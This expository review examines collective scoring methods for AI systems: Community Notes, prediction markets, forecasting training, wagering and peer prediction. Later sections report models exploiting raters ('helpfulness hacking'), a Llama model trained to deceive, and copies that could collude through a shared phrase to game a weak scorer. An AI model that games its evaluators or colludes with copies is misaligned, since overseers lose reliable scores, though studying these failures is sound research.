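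The experiment shows that a developer can train a model on publicly chosen principles without an obvious loss of ability. It is weaker evidence on whether the public got what it voted for because, as *C3AI* points out, nobody had examined how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The team also rewrote the statements people had voted on before using them to create the training data. And a principle that most people accept may not settle a hard case. For example, two people can both vote for "be compassionate" and disagree about what a compassionate chatbot would say to a suicidal user.

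### Is agreement the right target?

A model rewarded for pleasing every side may learn to write bland text. Li and colleagues expect this to happen if the helpfulness score is the only reward. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research, but have not tested this. Bakker and colleagues tested whether their earlier model just wrote statements that anyone would like. They sometimes left one or two members' opinions out of the model's input without telling the group. Those members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others on a seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the opinions of the particular group.

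Some critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two such objections. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of what to optimise already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several positions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their remaining disagreement. This is a good answer for a citizens' assembly, whose report can set out both sides, but it helps a developer less, because a chatbot talking with a suicidal user still has to respond in one way or another.

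Agreement may also be hardest to find where people most need a correction. In October 2026, eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reported that the system had left the vast majority of false claims about the US midterm elections without a visible note, including some promoted by X's owner, Elon Musk. DiResta (2026), who has long studied election rumours and built her own AI note writer, also warns in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that consensus has limits. A trained writer could make this gap worse. The Community Writer's model for choosing posts learns to predict which ones will get an approved note, and this favours skipping posts on which the two sides will never agree. The defence of requiring agreement is that the system would lose one side's trust if it showed notes that only the other side accepts.

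### Minority views and who takes part

Tessler and colleagues estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the Habermas Machine's first statements, equal to minorities' average share of divided groups, and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still drifted towards the majority. After deliberation, the majority had grown in about 30% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The number of majority-leaning statements that people had seen did not predict this drift, so repetition alone does not seem to explain it.

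*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI lets the majority's principles govern everyone. A developer could instead select principles that win support in every cluster of opinion, as the online voting tool Polis can do. But which principles are selected depends on which divisions the clusters capture. Andreou and Sirivianos found that ratings on X's Community Notes reflect at least two kinds of disagreement, one between left and right and one that they interpret as trust in institutions. The live system represents only one of these. They examined notes with at least 100 ratings that caused little disagreement between left and right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement of the second kind, and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and the researchers leave open whether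 X should publish them.

Participation is uneven too. A small minority of raters casts most of the ratings on X, and the smallest language communities publish fewer notes, mainly because their notes receive fewer ratings. Meta's version has attracted more than 1.4 million contributors but produced only about 50,000 notes. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) takes this as a sign that contributors may lose interest. AI writers could discourage them further. Indicator found that contributors are 5% more likely to write a second note if their first is published. It later reported that eight AI accounts had written half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. According to DiResta, X runs the six that dominate.

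Tessler and colleagues recruited a representative sample for their online assembly, which solves part of the problem, but people must still find time to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the limit on such systems and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would help only if they were faithful to the people they represent, and the model agents built from South Korean survey records were not.

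### Gaming by people and by models

Rankings stop group members from gaining influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but members can still misstate their order of preference, or write a more extreme opinion than they hold in the hope of pulling the compromise towards their real view. Tessler and colleagues say the process depends on participants contributing in good faith.

On X, a coordinated group can try to fake agreement between opponents. Its members could disagree on notes they do not care about, then all approve the same target note. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared. Li and colleagues propose verifying that each account belongs to a different person, limiting each account's influence and looking for coordinated voting. X publishes its ratings and algorithm, which lets outsiders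 search for manipulation but also lets attackers test their methods in advance.

A trained note writer can exploit the raters without any conspiracy. If people approve of confident wording and a long list of sources, training will reward both, whether or not the note is true. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking", and the models that Wen and colleagues trained exploited their evaluators in a similar way. Requiring approval from both camps removes errors that only one side would accept, but not errors that both sides miss.

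Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the examined Community Notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. The study is good evidence about notes written by people, but X did not yet allow AI to write notes at the time. Li and colleagues suggest giving raters AI assistants that argue for and against each note. Random audits by professional fact-checkers would also show whether accuracy was falling while the helpfulness score kept rising.

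## Prediction markets and wagers on questions that get an answer

The outcome of an election or an interest-rate decision eventually shows who predicted it correctly, without a jury or an auditor. A prediction market collects judgments about such outcomes in advance. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay 100 cents if the answer to a question is yes and nothing if it is no. If a contract costs 70 cents, someone who thinks the chance of a yes is 80% expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and such purchases push the price up. The price can therefore serve as a probability that reflects everyone's trades so far.

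An ordinary market needs somebody on the other side of each trade, and a question that interests only a few people may not attract anyone. The logarithmic market scoring rule, which *TimeSeek* (2026) credits to the economist Robin Hanson, solves this problem by having an operator accept every trade.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The market displays a probability for each possible answer. A trader who disagrees replaces these probabilities with new ones. Once the answer is known, the trader receives

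b × (ln(new probability of the actual answer) − ln(old probability of the actual answer))

and has to pay if the result is negative. The operator chooses the number b, which sets the size of the stakes. With b = 1, a trader who moves the probability of a yes from 0.5 to 0.7 gains ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 if the answer is yes, and loses 0.511 if it is no, because ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.511.

The trader cannot change the old probability, so their choice affects only the first term, the logarithmic score, and they again do best by reporting their true belief. A trader who believes the probability is 70% expects to gain 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082 by moving it from 0.5 to 0.7. A trader who agrees with the current probability expects to lose by changing it, and so does not trade.

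The rule also limits what the operator can lose. Let p₀ be the starting probability of the answer that turns out to be right, and p₁ to p_T its probability after each of T trades. The operator pays out a total of

b × [(ln p₁ − ln p₀) + (ln p₂ − ln p₁) + … + (ln p_T − ln p_{T−1})] = b × (ln p_T − ln p₀)

because all the terms in between cancel. The last probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed 0, and the total is at most −b ln p₀. If the operator starts all n answers at 1/n, this equals b ln n. Suppose three traders move a yes from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.6, then to 0.9. If the answer is yes, they receive 0.336, −0.154 and 0.405, which add up to 0.588. If it is no, they lose 1.609 between them and the operator keeps it. The most the operator can lose on a yes-or-no question with b = 1 is ln 2, or 0.693.

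The operator therefore pays only for the overall improvement, however many people trade, whereas each forecaster in the trial with Van Nostrand received a fee. With b = $100, the operator pays at most $69.31 for a yes-or-no question. A smaller b lowers this maximum but gives traders less reason to do research.

The argument for honesty in a market also depends on each person trading only once. Someone who plans to trade again might first move the probability the wrong way, wait for others to follow and then correct it. Moving it away and back costs nothing if nobody else trades in between, because the two payments cancel.

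On Polymarket, a large public market, traders instead buy from and sell to one another. Polymarket has been the main source of training data for models that forecast events.

### Outcomes or prices as the reward

A developer can reward a model for matching what happened or for matching the market price. The outcome is the ground truth, but it is noisy, as Levy (2025) illustrates with a die in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. When a six comes up, a model that correctly gave it a one-in-six chance gets a poor reward, while a reckless model that said 100% gets the highest possible reward.

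*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares market prices and outcomes as rewards by how well they estimate an event's hidden probability, meaning its probability given what was known when the question was asked. A single outcome is either 0 or 1, so the price will usually be closer. Over many similar questions, the luck in the outcomes averages out, but errors in the prices may not. Suppose the hidden probability is always 70% and the market always says 75%. The average of N outcomes has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/N), which falls below the market's five-point error after about 84 questions. This favours using prices for rare events, such as presidential elections, and using outcomes for questions that recur often. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the choice as trading variance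 for bias. It adds that a yes or no outcome reveals little about which search or step of reasoning helped, while a series of prices provides many intermediate targets.

Training a model only on market prices makes it hard for the model to surpass the market. If the market price implies a 60% chance and the model has good evidence for 80%, a reward for matching the price penalises the better-supported estimate. The model earns the highest reward by predicting the price exactly, including any mistake that traders make consistently. A model that learns from thousands of prices may still improve on individual ones by smoothing out their random errors.

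Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using prices alongside outcomes. They describe a method from earlier work by Halawi and colleagues that counts a forecast as correct if it is within 15 points of the price in the direction of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% would count. A developer could also reward forecasts based on outcomes while penalising distance from the price, with a smaller penalty where few people trade. It could also score a forecast against a later price, which reflects news since the forecast and is available before the event is settled.

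A model trained on outcome rewards may drift towards answers of 0% or 100% after enough passes over the same questions. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has stopped researching and reasoning properly.

### What training has achieved

Levy trained small Qwen models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, to match the prices of the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions. Each question came with a short AI-written news summary. Cross-entropy, which measures how far forecasts are from the prices, fell from 1.66 to 0.42 for the smallest model, compared with 0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The small model reproduced prices better than Sonnet, but this does not show that it was better at predicting events. All three sizes scored about the same after training, probably because the summaries contained too little information for a larger model to do better. Longer summaries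 helped Sonnet more than the small models.

When Levy rewarded outcomes instead, the models learned to answer 50% to every question. These runs used different questions and a Wikipedia tool in place of the summaries, so they can't be fairly compared with the price-trained runs. Levy later added that a known flaw in the training algorithm, which harms calibration, weakens the outcome results.

Other teams have trained models successfully with outcome rewards. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions. An ensemble of seven trained models reached a Brier score (the mean squared error of the forecasts against the outcomes) of 0.190. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The ensemble's simulated bets on Polymarket returned 10%, a profit of $52. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting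 company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The model's score on unseen questions from the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better).

Both projects gave the model its research in advance. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for itself during training. They used 2,113 settled Polymarket questions, hid the market price and filtered out anything published after each question's cutoff date. The reward was one minus the squared error. The trained model, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, became better calibrated and searched less (2.25 times per question instead of 3.8). On 265 later questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other commercial models. It cost about a twentieth as much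 as Opus.

That is still slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and the market scored 0.189. The team had left out questions on which the market was already nearly certain, so the test was hard. The filter may also have removed useful evidence, while traders had the latest news. In one published run, on whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026, the filter blocked two pages the model tried to open, and the model fell back on reasoning about his 2024 campaign.

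### How far models are from the market

When Afifi and colleagues gave the models market prices, scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, but no model reliably beat the market. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, but larger comparisons from the same year show a similar pattern.

The best-known forecasting benchmark is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute said the results were more consistent with parity than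 with an AI lead.

ForecastBench shows participants a market price for each of these questions, so matching superforecasters is not the same as beating the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price. Copying scores 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where answering 50% every time scores 50. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

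Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, at about 76.6 and 75.6, and each beat the market in a test without that correction. Dominus argues that the uncorrected tests are fair because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. These results are suggestive evidence that the best system adds information to the market price, though the superforecasters had answered only 57 of the settled market questions.

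The company Vaticinus Research (2026) reached a more negative conclusion about the models. In 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the information that leading models added to a liquid market's price stayed near zero and did not grow with scale. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one human round available. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the correlation is easy to check. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, are really a matter of looking up data.

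Some traders report much better results. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of a start-up says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. Successful traders are more likely to talk about their results, and the author acknowledges that another founder's stock-market gains might be luck. But large profits would not contradict the benchmarks, because traders can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, while a benchmark averages over every question.

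Where a liquid market exists, its price is therefore the better source of training labels, and it is free to collect. A trained forecaster is more useful for questions that nobody trades, but it has no price to draw on there, and its scores without prices are much weaker. Events never answer questions of value, so a market on them would have to settle in some other way.

### Wagers between models

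If a single model falls short of the market, a group of models might come closer by pooling what they know. The difficulty is deciding how much weight each one should get, because a model that wants influence can exaggerate its confidence. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose that each model submit a forecast and a wager, and that the wagers serve as weights in the combined forecast. Once the answer is known, each model receives

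w × (S − B − c × w)

Here w is the model's wager, S is the score of its forecast under a proper scoring rule, and B is a baseline, such as the average of the other models' scores weighted by their wagers. The constant c sets the penalty for large wagers. A model cannot affect B, so an honest forecast is its best choice whatever the others do. If its expected advantage over the baseline is A, its expected payment is wA − cw², which is highest at w = A/(2c). With c = 0.5, a model with an expected advantage of 0.2 should wager 0.2, and one that expects to do worse than the others should wager nothing. Under an older mechanism, the best wager was either zero or the maximum, so its size showed little about how much information a model had.

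As with the logarithmic rule, the sponsor may have to subsidise the game, but the loss is capped at an amount that does not depend on the number of participants. When the other models disagree, a model can make a small bet that is sure to make a profit. A second version removes this loophole by scoring the others' combined forecast instead of averaging their scores, but a model may then gain when a rival improves.

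Luo and colleagues tested the mechanism on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models' forecasts were fixed, and a small network added to each model learned from past payments how much to wager. The experiments therefore tested the wagers, and only the theorem supports the claim that the mechanism encourages honest forecasts.

In one test, four copies of a medical model answered questions about research papers, and only one copy, chosen at random each time, was given the paper's abstract. Weighting all copies equally gave an accuracy of 71.7%. Using wagers instead raised accuracy to 87.0%, about the same as the copy with the abstract alone (87.6%) and a central system that could read every copy's internal state (87.8%).

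The forecasting test used synthetic questions with known probabilities. Evidence often made the informed copy less certain, so weighting by confidence favoured the uninformed copies. The wagers always favoured the informed copy, but they worked less well in large groups. The informed copy alone had an error of 3.2. The combined forecast had an error of 2.2 with four copies but 12.6 with twelve, presumably because many small wagers from uninformed copies added up. The central system had an error of 1.8 with twelve copies.

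Four different models gained less from pooling. On medical exam questions without extra documents, wagers were 81.2% accurate, compared with 79.8% for the best single model and 82.7% for the central system.

### Five ways to coordinate one model

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) compared ways of organising several instances of Claude Opus 4.6, with no payments between them. They used 100 Polymarket questions that were settled after the model's training data ended. All instances could look up a question's details and price history but could not search the web.

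The Brier score equals the uncertainty of the questions (0.249 here) plus calibration error minus discrimination. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. Discrimination measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
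| Researcher, analyst and forecaster in sequence | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Three independent forecasts, combined | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| A planner with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Three forecasters who criticise one another | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Three forecasters who revise until they agree | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |
| Market price a day before settlement | 0.152 | | | |

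No arrangement beat the market. The sequence nearly matched it, but its agents could see past prices and may have stayed close to them. The researchers had predicted that forcing agreement would destroy useful differences, and the arrangement that forced agreement did have the lowest discrimination and the worst score, but none of the differences between arrangements was statistically significant in paired tests. Confirming the sequence's small lead over independent forecasts would take roughly 2,000 questions.

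The experiment also had no single forecast for comparison, so it cannot show whether coordination helped. It does suggest that combining independent forecasts is the cheapest sensible option, since criticism and planning cost two to three times as much without improving the score.

### What copies of a model can add by trading

When all the traders in a market that uses the logarithmic rule are copies of one model with the same information, the first copy moves the probability to its own estimate. If the others hold the same estimate, they expect to lose by moving the probability again, so trading stops and a hundred copies produce the same forecast as one.

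In practice, copies give somewhat different answers because language models generate text partly at random. Averaging removes some of this noise. If each copy's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.8, averaging three copies' estimates reduces the variance by 13%, and no number of copies can reduce it by more than 20%. A market averages the estimates only if copies treat the current price as evidence and move it part of the way toward their own estimates. If each copy replaces the price with its own estimate, the final price is just the last copy's estimate.

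Using different models from the same developer may not help much either. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six Claude and Qwen models about 3,000 Polymarket questions without letting them search. The average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 on questions settled before their training data ended and 0.62 on later ones. Most of the increase came from the Claude models.

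Trading can add more when the copies know different things, as in Luo and colleagues' test with the abstract, where the wagers showed which copy to trust. A developer could create such differences by giving each copy its own documents or a different part of the question to research. The market could then combine their findings, but it could not correct a mistaken assumption that all the copies had learned in training.

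## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

A prediction market needs an event that eventually settles the bets. When no event will settle a question, a designer can use peer prediction, which scores each participant's answer by how it relates to the others' answers rather than against an answer key. Economists developed it for reviews and surveys, and researchers have recently begun to use it to train language models.

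### From agreement to prediction

The simplest payment of this kind rewards two reviewers for giving the same verdict, but it gives a reviewer with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. Suppose 80% of the manuscripts a journal receives are sound, and each reviewer's impression is right 70% of the time. When a reviewer thinks a manuscript is flawed, there is still a 55% chance that a colleague will call it sound, because most manuscripts are. A reviewer paid for agreement therefore earns more on average by calling it sound too.

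*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a way round this. The reviewer reports only a verdict. The system converts it into the forecast that someone with that opinion should make about the colleague's verdict, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, "flawed" becomes a 45% forecast that the colleague will say "flawed", and "sound" becomes a 34% forecast that the colleague will say "flawed". Under the logarithmic score, a reviewer who thinks the manuscript is flawed expects −0.688 for saying so and −0.713 for saying "sound". Each reviewer therefore does best by being honest, as long as the others are honest. But the conversion requires knowing how many manuscripts are sound and how often reviewers are right, and a developer with a new kind of question doesn't have this information.

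### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed this requirement by asking people for more. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share of people who gave it / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People also receive a prediction score, which is zero if they predict the shares exactly and negative otherwise.

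The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who liked a film expect it to be more popular than people who disliked it do. Someone who liked the film should therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate how many people liked it, even if they know they are in a minority. Their honest answer is the one they expect to be more common than the group predicts.

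*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 80% of people say yes and predict that 95% will say the same. The other 20% know the answer, say no, and predict that 80% will say yes. Prelec's formula gives each "no" ln(0.20/0.066) = 1.11 and each "yes" ln(0.80/0.918) = −0.14. The related "surprisingly popular" rule also compares actual with predicted shares, but uses the comparison to choose an answer for the whole group. Here it chooses "no", although most people said yes. The rule depends on a minority who know the truth and foresee the majority's mistake.

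*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the scoring method on people by asking them which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The method heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying participants by their scores made them answer more truthfully.

### Source, target and expert

Prelec's method needs a fixed list of answers, because nobody can predict what share of people will write a particular paragraph. Qiu and colleagues adapted peer prediction to free text by having a language model estimate the probabilities:

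1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. The algorithm picks one answer as the source and another as the target.
3. A separate model, the expert, gives the probability of the target answer, first without seeing the source and then after reading it.
4. The source earns ln P(target given source) − ln P(target).
5. The algorithm repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up what each participant earned as a source.

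If the expert gives the target a probability of 0.2 without the source and 0.5 with it, the source earns ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If reading the source lowers the probability to 0.1, the source earns −0.69. An answer that doesn't change the expert's prediction earns nothing.

The expert does not need knowledge of the subject. It receives three earlier questions with answers from "Alice" and "Bob", followed by the new question and Alice's answer, and the program calculates how likely the expert was to produce Bob's actual answer. Answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so the probability of any exact text was tiny, but only the change in probability matters. Most of the text is reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the final conclusion does.

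In a conference talk, Qiu and colleagues asked their audience how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3, and then what a random person in the room would say. The correct answer is four, but three is tempting. Someone who can explain why it is four can also guess that many people will say three, whereas an argument for three gives no reason to expect that anyone would say four. Informed answers should therefore be more useful for predicting uninformed answers than the reverse.

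### What the theorems assume

Under the first theorem, if participants and experts share the same beliefs about how honest answers are related, then everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. The algorithm does not need to know those beliefs. A hypothetical example shows why honesty is rewarded. Two participants answer a yes-or-no question. Each one's honest answer is yes half the time, and their honest answers agree 80% of the time.

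| Behaviour | Source's expected score |
|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.19 |
| The source reverses its answer, and the expert believes it | −0.64 |
| Both always say yes, and the expert knows this | 0 |
| Both reverse their answers, and the expert knows this | 0.19 |

When both experts answer honestly, the expected score equals the mutual information between their answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Changing an honest answer according to some rule can lose information about the other answer but cannot add any. The last row shows that honesty may only tie for the highest expected score, because an expert who knows that everyone is lying can work out the honest answers from the lies.

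The second theorem lets beliefs differ, provided that each participant's and each expert's beliefs are independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε on average by lying. This holds with probability 1 − δ if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here I₀ limits how strongly one answer can change the probability of another, L₀ limits how far two agents can disagree about an answer's probability, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires 1,474 participants and 1,474 experts. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so this guarantee cannot explain its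 success.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine, and reworded them all to require a written answer. The questions had known answers, which the team used only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and one copy was told to give false but convincing answers. The expert, SmolLM-135M, had about a sixtieth as many parameters as each participant.

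The team first corrupted a copy of Llama by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. It then used 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to train the corrupted model to prefer the high-scoring ones. The training method, direct preference optimisation, learns from pairs without a separate reward model.

This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. The team also trained on pairs ranked by direct judging, in which a model scores each answer out of ten. That recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the peer-prediction expert.

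The experiment shows that training on the score can stop a model from lying. It provides little evidence that such training can give a model new knowledge, because it barely changed an ordinary Llama. Qiu and colleagues also scored all the answers in advance, so the model could not try out ways to exploit the expert. They take the result as a sign that the method withstands optimisation pressure, but a harder test would let the model keep producing new answers for the expert to score, as Kenton and colleagues did with their judge.

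### When a weak expert is enough

In a separate evaluation, the team instructed some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to answer deceptively, then checked how well the scores distinguished the two. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. The scores separated honest from deceptive answers better when the participants were much larger than the expert, and they still worked when the participants were more than 100 times its size. Direct judging failed at far smaller size gaps.

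Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone gains little from a witness, so honest and lying witnesses have similar effects on their predictions. A lie does much more damage to the predictions of a juror who has to rely on the witness. The pattern also appeared with participants from three model families and with one of the misleading models that Wen and colleagues had trained.

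The pattern is irregular, though. With the 360-million-parameter SmolLM as expert, the honest copy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as expert and the 7-billion-parameter version as participant, the honest copy scored higher on only 44% of questions, which is worse than chance.

Detecting wrong answers is harder than detecting deceptive ones. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Such correlations are usually low because correctness is binary.

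| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency-based method | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, peer prediction tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. A developer who has a capable and trustworthy judge should therefore ask it directly. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a few tasks with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but it requires such tasks, and the expert that does best on them may not suit questions that nobody can check.

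Results also varied by subject. When scores were averaged by domain, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The team suspects this is because models' beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. However, developers have the least need for a substitute for an answer key in mathematics.

Scoring two 8-billion-parameter participants on about 37,000 questions with a 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 hours on one GPU, while judging a single model directly takes 10 to 30 hours. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of participants, so scoring the large pools in the second theorem would take a great deal of computation.

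### The truth serum as a training reward

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used Prelec's formula as a reward, treating one model's repeated answers as those of a population. The model answers each true-or-false question 64 times, and each time predicts what percentage of people would say "true". Training favours responses that score above the group's average. The goal was to reduce sycophancy, the habit of giving the answer a user seems to want, so every training question included a statement of the user's opinion.

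Before training, the user's statement changed the answers of SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 23% of test questions; after training, it did so on 4%. Accuracy with the statement present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two points. Ordinary training on correct answers did slightly better with about one-eightieth of the compute, so the method makes sense only where labels are scarce. Sycophancy on these questions clearly fell in two of the five models trained and changed little in the other three.

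Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a very large group a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one, but their experiments suggest that such guarantees poorly predict the effects of training. They also tested a robust version of the truth serum, which guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium in any group of three or more, but it increased the share of changed answers by 11 points. A simpler mechanism with weaker guarantees reduced the share by 15 points. It rewards an answer for matching another, and gives a larger reward if that answer has been rare. The team conjectures that the extra reward for rare answers caused the reduction. However, rewarding only the predictions, regardless of the answer, reduced the share by 14 points, and the team cannot explain why. They ran each version only once.

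*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a score much like the one for source and target. Three small models answer a mathematics problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. Each earlier answer gets a score for how much it raises the probability of the reference. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three tests. Why this works is not obvious, because each model trains on its own answers, and hardest on the lowest-scoring ones, which should reinforce some of its mistakes.

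### When everyone gives the same answer

Participants might always give the same answer to save effort. Peer prediction does not reward this directly, because an expert who already expects "yes" learns nothing from another "yes". Under the truth serum, an answer that everyone gives and everyone predicts earns ln(1/1) = 0. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a large group cannot raise its expected score for answers above what honest answers would earn by agreeing on a common rule.

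But once all 64 responses are identical and predict as much, they all earn the same reward of zero, so training favors none of them and the model stays where it is. The model can also earn rewards as it moves toward a unanimous answer. If 90% of the group says "true" while the predictions are still at 70%, "true" earns ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 and "false" earns ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10, which pushes the remaining 10% toward "true".

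In two of the team's training runs, the model ended up always giving the same answer. Both runs scored very well on the team's measure of sycophancy, because a model that always gives the same answer never changes it to please a user. The problem was visible only in the models' accuracy, which had fallen to about 50% in one of the runs. A developer without known answers can't measure accuracy and would need another warning sign. The team suggests monitoring how much the answers vary.

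A group in which everyone reverses their answers is also stable, because it scores the same as an honest group. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce such a group, because an ordinary model starts out mostly honest and any mixture of honest and reversed answers scores worse. That argument is weaker for a model that starts out deceptive.

### Collusion

Both of Qiu and colleagues' theorems consider one participant who lies while the others stay honest. They also ran tests that varied the number of deceptive participants among four copies of Llama. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies outscored the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

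The team also checked whether each deceptive copy would have scored higher by answering honestly while the others kept lying. With the small expert, honesty scored higher on the whole, even with three liars. This is encouraging for training, where a model learns by comparing the scores of its own possible answers. But the deceptive copies had not agreed on a common lie. Each had instructions to be wrong and convincing, so the test shows what happens when many participants lie separately.

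Copies of one model could coordinate without communicating. For example, they could all learn to open with the same odd phrase, chosen according to the wording of the question. The phrase in the source would help a weak expert predict the phrase in the target, so every copy would score higher without becoming more truthful. The first theorem rules this out only by assuming that the expert's predictions take the participants' strategies into account. In the training experiment, the expert was a small model that did not learn, so a participant with enough attempts might discover such a trick. Using participants from different developers, or a different expert each time, would make it harder for participants to settle on the same phrase.

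### Errors that the whole pool shares

At best, peer prediction rewards participants for reporting what they believe. Mytsyk and colleagues accept that their reward will preserve the error if a model's beliefs are wrong. The method can correct a mistaken majority only if some participants know the right answer, as in the Philadelphia example.

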